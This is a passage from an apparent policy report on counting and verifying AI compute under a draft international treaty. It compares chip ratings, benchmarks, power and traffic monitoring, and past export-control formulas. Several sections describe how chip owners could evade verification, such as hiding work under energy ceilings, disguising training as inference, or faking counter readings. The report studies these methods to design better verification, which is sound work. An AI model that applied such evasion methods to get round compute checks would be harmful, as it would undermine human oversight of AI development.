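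That score is also theoretical. When Epoch checked it on the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. If the H200 falls short by the same proportion, the GB300 keeps its eightfold advantage. If the H200 reaches its prediction, the advantage drops to fourfold, almost exactly what TPP gives. The choice of measure also affects estimates of the world's total capacity. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips made up about 73 per cent of the inference capacity and 50 per cent of the peak 8-bit speed.

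Benchmark suites measure real systems. Artificial Analysis, for example, replays recorded coding-agent sessions and reports how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. It keeps its test set private so that entrants can't tune their software to it, according to NVIDIA's post about its own results. NVIDIA claims its GB300 racks serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s.

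Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, measure usage, but they must be combined with a peak rating to compare different chips or set an upper limit on operations. At the H800's FP8 peak, DeepSeek's 2.66 million chip-hours allow up to 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly six times what V3 used. The limit is loose, but DeepSeek couldn't have exceeded it by writing better software.

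### Should a treaty count peak or delivered performance?

The main argument for a peak rating is that a state that fears a secret training run wants to know the most a rival's cluster could do. Two inspectors with the same specifications will calculate the same peak, and peak figures are available for many more chips than any benchmark covers. Reuther and colleagues survey accelerators from the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere by peak speed, which they consider the most effective measure for sorting chips by use. A maker can publish a false peak, but inspectors can check the number of matrix units and the clock speed.

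Owners can easily lower a benchmark score by running old software, serving too few users or slowing the clock. Inspectors would struggle to prove intent, because honest results vary widely. In MLPerf's test of the model Qwen3-VL, where nobody had a reason to do badly, eight B300s from the cloud company Nebius scored slightly below eight B200s from Dell, despite having 50 per cent more TPP. NVIDIA's own GB300s scored 56 per cent higher per chip than Nebius's B300s, with only 11 per cent more TPP.

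Supporters of benchmarks could answer that a treaty should rate each chip model by the best score anyone has achieved with it. An owner would then gain nothing from running chips badly. Chipmakers and cloud companies already compete to publish high scores, so the rule would work well for an H100, and it would also work for TPUs, which outsiders can rent. It would work less well for an Ascend sold only in China, where Beijing could influence who tests the chip and what they publish.

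Best scores also change constantly. SemiAnalysis updates its InferenceX benchmark continuously because, according to its *About InferenceX*, fixed benchmarks soon become obsolete and entrants often submit software built only for the test. Tom's Hardware reports that the benchmark runs nightly. If a treaty adopted such scores, an 18 per cent software improvement would raise an owner's total from 14 H100-equivalents to 16.5, breaking the 16-chip limit even though the owner had bought nothing.

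The parties would also have to negotiate the rules of the test. In March 2026, NVIDIA used SemiAnalysis's data to claim that its GB300 had the lowest cost per token, based on FP4 and a setting that guesses three tokens ahead. Hardwareluxx's *GTC 2026* (2026) describes AMD's reply, which used the same benchmark. In that comparison, AMD's MI355X was cheaper when both chips used FP8 and no guessing. For tests with agents, negotiators would also have to decide which equipment to count, because according to SemiAnalysis the results depend on moving stored conversations between servers and on spare memory and disks outside the accelerators.

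Gupta and colleagues argue that developers can sidestep TPP thresholds, which are based on peak ratings, by using more efficient training software. They mention tests in which mixing number formats made training up to 2.5 times faster than FP32 alone. Software that raises utilisation can speed up a cluster running at 30 per cent by at most 3.3-fold, and the peak rating already includes that gain. Gains from better algorithms have no such limit, but a benchmark that runs a fixed model would miss them too.

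Another objection is that operations on different chips aren't the same unit of work. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a Korean chip, FuriosaAI's RNGD, which is built around a more general operation than ordinary matrix multiplication and does more computation for each piece of data it moves. That operation still consists of MACs, so TPP can count it. Moving less data should raise the RNGD's utilisation, but that isn't a reason to change its peak rating.

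Fairness is a harder problem, because equal limits in TPP would favour the side whose chips get closer to their peak. On the training figures above, Huawei's chips deliver 13 to 30 per cent less work per unit of TPP than NVIDIA's. Beijing could raise this disadvantage, but it is small next to the threefold yearly gain from algorithms that the treaty's drafters expect, and Huawei could reduce it within the limits by improving its software.

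The argument for peak ratings is much weaker if a treaty also limits how many AI agents a state can run. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP but can differ by a factor of two at running agents, and in Epoch's model the GB300's lead over the H200 is about twice its lead in TPP. The draft mainly restricts training, so the work that TPP predicts worst is mostly outside its scope.

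## What could an external module measure on chips from different makers?

A chip's rating normally comes from its maker, so a state that distrusts the maker would want its own measurement. An external module could confirm a chip's rated capacity, which inspectors need to do only once per chip model, or on a sample from each delivery. It could also meter usage, which requires monitoring the chip whenever it is switched on. Metering is much harder because the owner decides what runs on the chip and wants to keep models and data secret. None of the devices described below can yet count a chip's operations if its owner doesn't cooperate, and none of the experiments used a Huawei Ascend, a Google TPU or a wafer-scale chip.

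### Where a module could sit

The closest an external module could get to the computation is a tap between the processor and its memory, inside the chip's package, or on the links that join GPUs in one server. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect a tap in either place to be very difficult to build. It would have to keep up with terabytes of data a second, NVIDIA's links are proprietary, and makers package the memory together with the chip.

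A tap on a server's network cards, or on the switches between servers, is more practical. These parts carry about 100 GB/s, follow more open standards and can be removed separately. But the tap would miss traffic between the GPUs inside one server. Even at that rate, recording everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the module would have to keep only random samples.

A power sensor can measure the supply to one chip, one server or a whole building. A few ordinary electricity meters can cover a building, but metering each chip may mean redesigning servers to fit thousands of sensors. Two 2026 experiments avoided this by using an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a plug-in card with its own supply cable that a probe can clip around. The H100 SXM, which the draft treaty uses as its unit, takes its power through the server's board and has no such cable. Wherever the sensors are, inspectors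 would have to seal them and look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

### Checking a declared rating

The simplest check is a timed test. An inspector gives the chip a matrix multiplication with a known number of operations and times it on an independent clock. Multiplying two 2,048-by-2,048 matrices takes 2 × 2,048³, or about 17 billion, operations. At its full FP16 speed, an H100 would finish 100,000 of these in 1.74 seconds. If it takes 2.2 seconds, it has reached 79 per cent of its peak.

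Timed tests normally fall short of a chip's published peak. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ran matrix multiplications on an NVIDIA A100 and reached 247 of its 312 TFLOP/s in FP16. In 8-bit integers they reached 308 trillion operations per second, less than half of the published 624 trillion. They were studying energy use, so a program better tuned for speed would come closer. Still, a timed test, like the US laboratory tests of chips bound for China, can show that a declared rating is too low but not that it is correct.

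An owner who wanted a low rating could slow the clock, restrict the chip through its firmware or supply poor software. Inspectors could choose the chips at random and bring their own test program, but they would need the maker's documentation to write a fast one for an Ascend or a TPU.

Timed tests are also the most direct way to find out which number formats a chip supports. Inspectors can repeat the test in FP16, FP8 and FP4 to see which format determines the TPP. To check for sparsity support, they can time the same multiplication with random weights and then with most of the weights set to zero. A chip that skips zeros will finish the second run sooner. On an H100, this works only if the zeros follow NVIDIA's 2:4 pattern and the program turns the feature on, so inspectors need to know how a chip's sparsity feature works before they test for it.

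Inspectors can find the true maximum by taking a chip apart. Baker and colleagues suggest grinding away a sample chip layer by layer, scanning each layer, and counting the circuits to work out how many operations the chip performs per clock cycle. Measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions could then confirm the clock speed. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by scanning different layers on different copies.

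On an H100, the scan would also find the 48 matrix units that NVIDIA disables. Counting them would raise the rating by 9 per cent, to 17,280 TPP, so inspectors would have to judge whether the owner could switch them on. A wafer is too expensive to destroy routinely, but its cores are copies of one design, so scanning a small piece would be enough.

### The chip's own counters

NVIDIA's GPUs have built-in sensors that software can read while a job is running. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second. The readings cover how busy the GPU and its memory are, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host, the ordinary processor that loads programs and data onto the GPU.

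None of the nine is a count of operations. The closest is GPU utilisation, but this is the share of time in which some program was running, so it can read 100 per cent while most of the matrix units sit idle. An inspector could get an upper limit on operations by multiplying the busy time by the clock speed and the operations per clock cycle. For an H100 that was busy for half an hour at 1.2 GHz instead of its usual 1.83 GHz, the FP16 limit would be 990 × 1.2 ÷ 1.83 = 649 TFLOP/s, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations over the half-hour. The limit would double if the owner had used FP8, and these readings don't show which format was used.

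The H100 also has finer counters for floating-point operations and instructions, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. They could reveal the number format if they counted each format separately, but using them continuously may be impractical. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring scheme based on one of NVIDIA's profiling tools that added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to a program's running time.

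A bigger problem is that the owner's software reads out the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an owner could invent the readings or replay old ones from a permitted job, so the counters are only as reliable as their protection. Ansari describes two designs for protected metering. One scatters thousands of security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The other puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case with the accelerator, where it would monitor every instruction and piece of data going in or out. Neither has a working prototype, according to Ansari, who cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years to deploy the technology in enough chips.

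Counters also have to be interpreted differently for each chip. Rahman and Tajdari trained software to recognise AI training from the nine readings on nine NVIDIA GPU models, and it was right 98.2 per cent of the time. Software trained on one data-centre model and tested on another was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but software trained on a consumer card was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre GPUs. Huawei, Google and Cerebras have their own monitoring tools, so a treaty would need separate software and tests for each.

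### Traffic between chips and to the host

Chips that share a training job exchange data at regular intervals. In the earlier example of two servers training a model with 10 billion weights, each server sends 20 gigabytes of gradients after every step. A tap on the link could count the steps by counting these bursts. But the burst is the same size whether a server has processed 100,000 tokens since the last one or a million, so the number of operations per step could differ by a factor of ten. Without more information, the only firm upper limit on the operations in a step is the chips' peak speed multiplied by the time between bursts.

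To count operations properly, the verifier needs to know what the traffic contains. Baker and colleagues outline a procedure in which taps log random samples of everything that enters or leaves the accelerators, including the small programs that run on them. The verifier re-runs the samples on a secured computer that both sides have vetted. If the samples match the declared job, the verifier can calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the number of tokens. The taps, analysis software and secured computers still need development.

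Samples could also reveal the format of the numbers that the chips exchange. This may differ from the format used for arithmetic, since a chip can multiply in FP4 and send the results in BF16. Owners could limit what the samples reveal by encrypting the traffic, using a training method that exchanges data rarely, or keeping a small job inside one server so that its traffic doesn't pass through the tap.

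The method would also differ by maker. A passive splitter can copy the signal on Huawei's optical links by diverting part of the light, but it wouldn't work on the copper cables in NVIDIA's racks. Google's grid of TPUs has no central switch to tap. The equivalent traffic on a wafer-scale chip never leaves the silicon.

Traffic from the host is lighter and easier to record, but harder to convert into operations. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and a stored token takes about 4 bytes. A gigabyte of training text corresponds to about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations for a model with 10 billion weights, and ten times as many for one with 100 billion. An owner could lower the apparent total by generating synthetic text on the accelerators or by training on the same text several times.

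A third place to watch is the connection between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway device that computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data passing through. The owner keeps the data, and auditors can later ask for random pieces, check them against the hashes and re-run the declared work. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one with 96 per cent probability, however much traffic there was.

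The gateway uses optical splitters so each side can monitor the other's equipment, which removes the need for a processor that both trust. It also rewrites the timing and headers of data packets to erase hidden messages. Because it sits outside the cluster, it would work the same way for Huawei Ascends, Google TPUs and wafer-scale chips.

The gateway would be a crude meter of compute. Chatbot services usually send each token with about 200 bytes of formatting, so a gigabyte of outgoing traffic is roughly 5 million tokens. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, generating them takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or three minutes at an H100's peak FP8 speed. If the operator sends several tokens at a time, the true amount of compute is several times higher. The gateway also wouldn't detect hidden training as it happened, but it is meant to make it very hard to get the resulting model out. Cankaya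 and colleagues have published only a design, and they estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration version.

### A ceiling from energy

Every operation uses energy, so the electricity a chip has consumed limits how many operations it can have performed. An H100 draws up to 700 W and performs up to 990 trillion FP16 operations per second, which is about 1.4 trillion operations per joule. A megawatt-hour is 3.6 billion joules, so it allows about 5 × 10²¹ FP16 operations. In FP8 it allows about 10²², which is the draft treaty's lower training threshold. Reaching the prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations on H100s would take at least 98 megawatt-hours in FP8.

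The same calculation gives very different results for other hardware. The table uses commonly quoted power figures, which are for complete systems except in the first two rows. The Huawei figure is an estimate by SemiAnalysis.

| Hardware | Peak rate | Power | Operations per joule | Operations per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 990 TFLOP/s, FP16 | 700 W | 1.4 trillion | 5.1 × 10²¹ |
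| One H100 | 1,980 TFLOP/s, FP8 | 700 W | 2.8 trillion | 1.0 × 10²² |
| Server with eight H100s | 7.9 PFLOP/s, FP16 | 10.2 kW | 0.8 trillion | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| Huawei CloudMatrix, 384 Ascend 910Cs | 300 PFLOP/s, FP16 | About 560 kW | 0.5 trillion | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Google Ironwood pod | 42,500 PFLOP/s, probably FP8 | About 10 MW | 4.3 trillion | 1.5 × 10²² |
| Cerebras machine, one WSE-3 | 125 PFLOP/s, format unstated | About 23 kW | 5.4 trillion | 2.0 × 10²² |

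An inspector who used the single H100's FP16 figure for every chip would overstate the CloudMatrix ceiling by a factor of 2.6. For Ironwood, even the H100's FP8 figure is too low by a third, so a TPU owner could do a lot of undeclared work within the apparent limit. The wafer's ceiling depends on its dense speed, which is unresolved. If that speed is only an eighth of the advertised rate, the ceiling is 2.4 × 10²¹ operations per megawatt-hour instead of 2.0 × 10²².

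A meter on a whole server also measures the power used by components other than the accelerators, such as fans and ordinary processors. In a server with eight H100s, these use almost half of the power. The owner could turn some of them down and leave more of the metered power for the accelerators, so anyone setting a safe ceiling has to assume that nearly all the electricity reaches the accelerators.

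Even for a single chip, these figures aren't strict maximums. The A100's peak speed and 400 W power limit imply 1.28 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FP16 operation. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests, the least energy-intensive FP16 operations took 1.10 picojoules, so the chip did 17 per cent more work per joule than its specifications imply. If the H100 has the same margin, its maximum would be about 6 × 10²¹ operations per megawatt-hour. Chips also use less energy per operation at lower voltages, which the team couldn't test. A treaty would therefore need the lowest energy per operation measured for each chip model across a range of clock speeds and data.

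### How much work a meter could miss

An energy ceiling is far above what most chips do, so an owner could hide work beneath it. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much work could be hidden in a scenario where the owner declares a job, the verifier confirms that it ran in the declared format, and a perfect meter records the total energy.

The owner can hide work by choosing the data for the declared job. Multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers, so an FP16 operation on an A100 uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending on the data. If the declared job runs on low-energy data, the owner can use the energy saved for hidden work, and the total will still look consistent with the declared job. A hidden operation in 8-bit integers uses as little as 0.51 picojoules. The chip's power draw between jobs also varies by about 41 W, which can hide a little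 more work.

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared job leaves free. If *u* is the declared job's share of the chip's FP16 capacity, the two limits on hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, are:

limit from energy = *u* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

limit from time = 2 × (1 − *u*)

The 2 appears because 8-bit integers run at twice the speed of FP16. The smaller limit applies, and the worst case is where the two limits meet, at *u* = 0.42. Both then equal 1.16, so a chip that is officially 42 per cent busy could hide more operations than it could perform running FP16 at full capacity. If the hidden work is also in FP16, the worst case falls to 0.66.

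These are theoretical limits, and a single schedule may not be able to reach all the extremes at once. The team also tested a real attack, in which a cheating run hid work equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

More information lowers the limit considerably:

| Condition, added to those above it | Largest hidden work, as a share of FP16 capacity |
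|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the format of the declared job | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared job on its own hardware and knows the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs as much energy as a real 8-bit language model | 0.071 |
| The verifier rules out the low power draw of a chip that hasn't started work | 0.059 |

The second condition depends on the chip's clock speed, which no one can yet measure reliably from outside. Without it, re-running the job leaves the limit at about 1. An antenna might pick up the clock, but the team hasn't tested this. The third condition is a reasonable assumption, because operations on zeros compute nothing useful. Layers from a real language model use at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, five times the figure for zeros. But the team measured only two arrangements of one model's layers, and some other useful computation may use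 less energy.

Calibrating with another maker's hardware could undo part of the improvement. Three more A100s gave results within 2 to 3 per cent of the first, which is encouraging for chips of the same model. If the verifier's hardware came from a different maker, the team assumes a larger mismatch of 0.2 picojoules per operation, which would raise the limit in the second row from 0.34 to about 0.54. The team also took its energy readings from the A100's own counter, and an external meter would add errors from power conversion and cooling.

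The number format can't be determined from power readings, because many low-energy operations can use as much energy as a few high-energy ones. On the A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit integers on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for FP32 on the most demanding data. For the same reason, a meter can't distinguish a chip that multiplies many zeros from one that does less work on ordinary numbers. Energy use also doesn't match the weights that existing rules give to each format. A hidden 8-bit operation used about 0.7 times as much energy as an FP16 one, whereas TPP counts it as 0.5 of an FP16 operation and the draft's training limits count it as 1.

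### Recognising training from its power draw

Changes in a chip's power draw are more useful for identifying the kind of work than for counting operations. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces of the current flowing into an H200, covering 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. Training stands out mainly because each step ends with a weight update, when memory speed limits the chip and it briefly draws less current. The results changed little when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 measurements, so a much cheaper sensor might do.

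Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the others, and it detected at least 99 per cent of the training hidden by three of them. The fourth mixed ordinary inference with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The software detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent once they added a rule to look for the brief dip in current.

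If a method relies on examples of forbidden work, an owner could invent a disguise that isn't among them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. This suits a treaty covering several makers, because inspectors could record permitted work on each owner's chips and wouldn't have to transfer a detection model from NVIDIA's hardware to Huawei's.

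On one H200 running a small language model, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need to dismiss most of them automatically.

The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work used to set its alarm threshold. Kimpson's recording had 340 five-second windows. When he added 18 windows of training, 90 seconds in all, the monitor missed every window of training that ran alongside inference in one test. Testing it on ordinary training wouldn't have exposed the problem, because it still flagged more than 99 per cent of that. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chip completely while making the recording.

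Both H200 experiments used a probe that registers changes in current but not its steady level, so it can't measure total energy. A module that detected training and also enforced an energy ceiling would need a second sensor.

A meter for a whole building might also detect training. Thousands of chips training together alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, so their combined power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this and found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a day. In small-scale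 tests, this disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model.

These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the detector, and an owner who trained without synchronised steps would not produce the rhythm.

### Matching declared work to chip-hours

Verifiers could combine these signals by comparing the work an owner declares with the hours its chips were active. Chip-hours are easy to measure with an electricity meter on each server's feed, and cloud companies already use them for billing. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that the declared work ran efficiently, calculating how many chip-hours it needed, and asking the owner to explain any additional chip-hours.

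DeepSeek's V3 run shows how large the error could be. It took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.66 million chip-hours. If a verifier assumed that the chips reached 50 per cent of their FP16 peak, the run would account for only 1.85 million chip-hours. At full FP8 speed, the other 810,000 would be enough for 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly six times the draft treaty's limit, so an honest developer would appear to have hidden a prohibited run. If the verifier instead assumed DeepSeek's actual 35 per cent, a developer who secretly reached 50 per cent could hide the same number of chip-hours.

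Declared operation counts are also uncertain, because chips may repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that an owner declares as 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An owner who didn't repeat any calculations could claim to have done so and use the extra operations for something else. To prevent this, verifiers could re-run parts of the job or cap the number of repeated operations they accept.

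### Charging every chip at its rated capacity

If none of these measurements is reliable enough, a treaty could assume the worst. It would charge every declared chip for running at full rated speed whenever it was powered:

charged operations = peak rate × time powered

Assuming that every powered chip runs at its full rating requires only a chip count, a rating for each model and a meter that detects whether the power is on. Idle A100s drew at least 63 W in Kimpson and colleagues' energy tests, so a meter on an individual chip could easily distinguish a powered chip from one that is off. Owners could lower their measured total only by switching chips off, not by running slow software, disguising training or falsifying counter readings.

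The draft treaty's training limits count operations in any short format equally, so the charge has to use the chip's fastest format:

| Chip | Fastest rate | Charge per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 1,500 trillion/s, 8-bit integers | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,980 TFLOP/s, FP8 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Google Ironwood | 4,614 TFLOP/s, probably FP8 | 4.0 × 10²⁰ |
| NVIDIA B300 | 14,060 TFLOP/s, FP4 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
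| Cerebras WSE-3 | 125,000 TFLOP/s, format unstated | 1.1 × 10²² |

Judged by its advertised speed, one wafer would pass the lower training threshold in a day. This would give Cerebras a strong reason to publish its dense speed, since the rule penalises makers whose ratings are unclear.

The charge can show that a small site did not complete a prohibited run. Sixteen H100s powered for a month would be charged 8.2 × 10²² operations, which is too few for such a run, whatever the owner did with them. But the charge greatly overstates the use of large sites. DeepSeek's chips reached about 17 per cent of their FP8 peak, so the charge would have been about six times the true total. For chips generating text, it could be ten times or more. A data centre with 1,000 H100s that only served chatbot users would be charged 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations a year, 62 times the limit.

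The owner of a large site would therefore need inspectors to subtract hours of permitted work from the total, using evidence such as Kimpson's power recordings. The evidence would have to be extremely accurate. A thousand H100s at full FP8 speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in 5.8 days, or 1.6 per cent of a year, so inspectors could misjudge at most that share of the chip-hours. For 100,000 H100s, the time falls to 1.4 hours, or 0.016 per cent of a year.

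## What counting rule could rival states agree on and keep current?

Counting every powered chip at its rated capacity works only if both sides accept the ratings. Governments have agreed on a formula for rating computers before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary forum, founded in 1996, whose members coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. They used a common measure of computer performance until 2005, then adopted another. Russia is a member, but China is not. The arrangement covers what members sell abroad, not what they own, so an unfair rating could reduce a member's sales but would not make it give up any of its own machines.

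### Composite theoretical performance

The first measure was composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rule that replaced it for computers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), includes the full method. An exporter worked out how many operations each computing element could perform per second, then multiplied that rate by a factor for the length of the numbers:

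length factor = 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96)

The factor falls much more slowly than TPP's weighting as numbers get shorter:

| Bits | CTP length factor | CTP weight, 16 bits = 1 | TPP weight, 16 bits = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The old CTP weights are closer to the training evidence, in which an 8-bit operation is worth almost as much as a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation is worth at least 0.6 of one. But they would rate NVIDIA's B300 at 6.4 H100s, well above both its TPP rating (3.6) and the training it could do with the FP4 recipe (about 4.7). CTP overshoots because it rates a chip as if it did all its work in its best format.

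TPP shares this best-format clause with CTP, along with two other features. Under CTP, exporters used the longer length when an operation's two inputs differed in length, and they relied on speeds certified by the manufacturer.

CTP differed most from TPP in how it added up processors. The first element counted in full. If the elements shared memory, each further one counted for 75 per cent. Otherwise, elements 2 to 32 counted for 75 per cent each, elements 33 to 64 for 60 per cent, elements 65 to 256 for 45 per cent, and any beyond that for 30 per cent. Most elements with links slower than 20 megabytes per second counted for even less.

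If each chip is treated as one element, the 72 GPUs in an NVIDIA GB200 rack count as 47, and the 384 chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix count as 168. Huawei's lead over NVIDIA in 16-bit arithmetic then falls from 1.67 times to 1.12 times. A treaty cap in CTP would therefore have favored Huawei for linking many weaker chips. The link-speed condition of 20 megabytes per second would have no effect today, since an H100's NVLink is 45,000 times faster.

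### Adjusted peak performance

By 2005, exporters sometimes needed a maker's confidential design details to calculate CTP, and experts still disagreed on the result. Cheap processors had gained instructions for the short numbers used in video and sound, which made CTP overstate their scientific computing power by as much as a factor of two. The United States and Japan proposed a replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the members accepted it unanimously.

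APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT):

APP = weight × peak speed in 64-bit or longer arithmetic, added up over all the processors

APP gives a weight of 0.9 to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 to all others. The officials who chose these weights started from the share of peak speed that each class reached on real applications. APP is therefore a peak rating with a rough correction for delivered performance.

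The Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) formula would be useless for AI because it gives a score of zero to any chip that can't do 64-bit arithmetic, which appears to include Google's TPUs and Cerebras's wafers. An H100 reaches 34 TFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64). Its GPU cores work on groups of 32 numbers, and a vector processor must work on at least 64, so the H100 gets the 0.3 weight for non-vector processors and its APP should be about 10 weighted teraflops (WT).

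The American guide requires a rating system to be easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit, and to give each computer a single number. These requirements explain why members didn't add memory or links to the formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security had considered such formulas, and even a plain count of processors, but found that they raised problems of definition or needed more confidential data than CTP did.

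APP rated clusters poorly. Under the guide, exporters didn't add together the ratings of servers joined by standard networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. In one of its examples, a server with four AMD processors rates 0.00624 WT, and a cluster of any number of these servers has the same rating. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors of the same speed rates 6.39 WT, about 1,000 times as much, because Cray designed a custom network for it. Most AI clusters use InfiniBand or Ethernet between servers, so a treaty with this rule would give a cluster of 100,000 H100s the same rating as one of its servers.

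### A limit that kept moving

US officials revised the export threshold seven times between 1993 and January 2002, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The threshold rose almost a thousandfold, mostly in the last two years of that period.

The last of these changes raised the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The government justified this by repeating a computer industry claim that ten companies would soon sell servers at the new level. GAO asked all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Washington also raised the threshold without the consensus of the other Wassenaar members, and State Department officials told GAO that this could make later agreements harder.

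The members set the first APP threshold at 0.75 WT in December 2005. According to the American rule, this level took account of the clusters China had already built from ordinary parts, so China influenced the number even though it had no say in setting it. The members raised the limit in December 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, which reprints the summary of the American rule. They raised it again in 2013 and 2015, and by 2023 it had reached 70 WT, 93 times the original figure.

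Members review the lists every year and change them by consensus, but each government then has to update its own law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016) took effect nine months after the meeting. For the 2009 increase, the president did not even report to Congress until 14 months after the meeting. The European Union adopted the December 2024 list in November 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The FP16 speed of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubles every 1.43 years, so after a 14-month delay a new chip could be about 1.8 times as fast as the one the negotiators had in mind.

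Wassenaar's members raised their threshold to free ordinary computers from controls, which pleased exporters. The draft AI treaty's cluster limit would instead have to fall as algorithms improve, so each revision would further restrict the states that had to approve it.

### Four equal fleets, counted four ways

An equal cap favours the side whose chips the rule undercounts. To show how much the rule matters, the table compares one Google Ironwood pod, which has about 340 million TPP, with quantities of other systems that have about the same total TPP: 79 NVIDIA GB300 racks, 71 CloudMatrix systems or 170 Cerebras wafers. It assumes that Ironwood's advertised speed is in FP8 and that its FP16 speed is half that. It also treats Cerebras's advertised speed as a dense FP16 rate, the most generous reading.

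| Fleet | TPP, millions | Peak FP16 rate, PFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Training work delivered in 16 bits, PFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 NVIDIA GB300 racks | 341 | 14,200 | 45,500 | 5,400–6,100 |
| 71 Huawei CloudMatrix systems | 341 | 21,300 | 87,300 | 6,400 |
| One Google Ironwood pod | 340 | 21,300 | 67,900 | No comparable figure |
| 170 Cerebras wafers | 340 | 21,300 | 3,570,000 | No comparable figure |

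The last column assumes that these newer systems reach the same shares of peak speed that Meta reported for H100s (38 to 43 per cent) and Huawei reported for Ascends (30 per cent).

If inspectors count only FP16 speed, the NVIDIA fleet drops from a four-way tie to last place, because a third of its TPP comes from its extra speed in FP4. If they count memory bandwidth, the wafers lead by a factor of 41 and the NVIDIA fleet is still last. The wafer fleet's size is the least certain of the four. If Cerebras's dense FP16 speed were an eighth of the advertised figure, matching the pod would take 1,360 wafers.

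The comparison between NVIDIA and Huawei depends on which NVIDIA racks the United States owns. The next table also includes a fleet of 118 older GB200 racks, which has the same total TPP:

| Counting rule | Ascend fleet ÷ GB300 fleet | Ascend fleet ÷ GB200 fleet | Side that gains, compared with TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 1.0 | 1.0 | |
| Peak FP16 rate | 1.5 | 1.0 | United States, if it owns GB300s |
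| Memory bandwidth | 1.9 | 1.3 | United States |
| Training delivered in 16 bits | 1.05–1.2 | 0.7–0.8 | United States with GB300s, China against GB200s |
| Training delivered, NVIDIA mostly in FP4 | 0.3–0.35 | 0.25–0.3 | China |

The last row uses upper limits for the speedup from FP4 training, 3.4 times on a GB300 and 2.8 times on a GB200, so the true ratios are probably higher.

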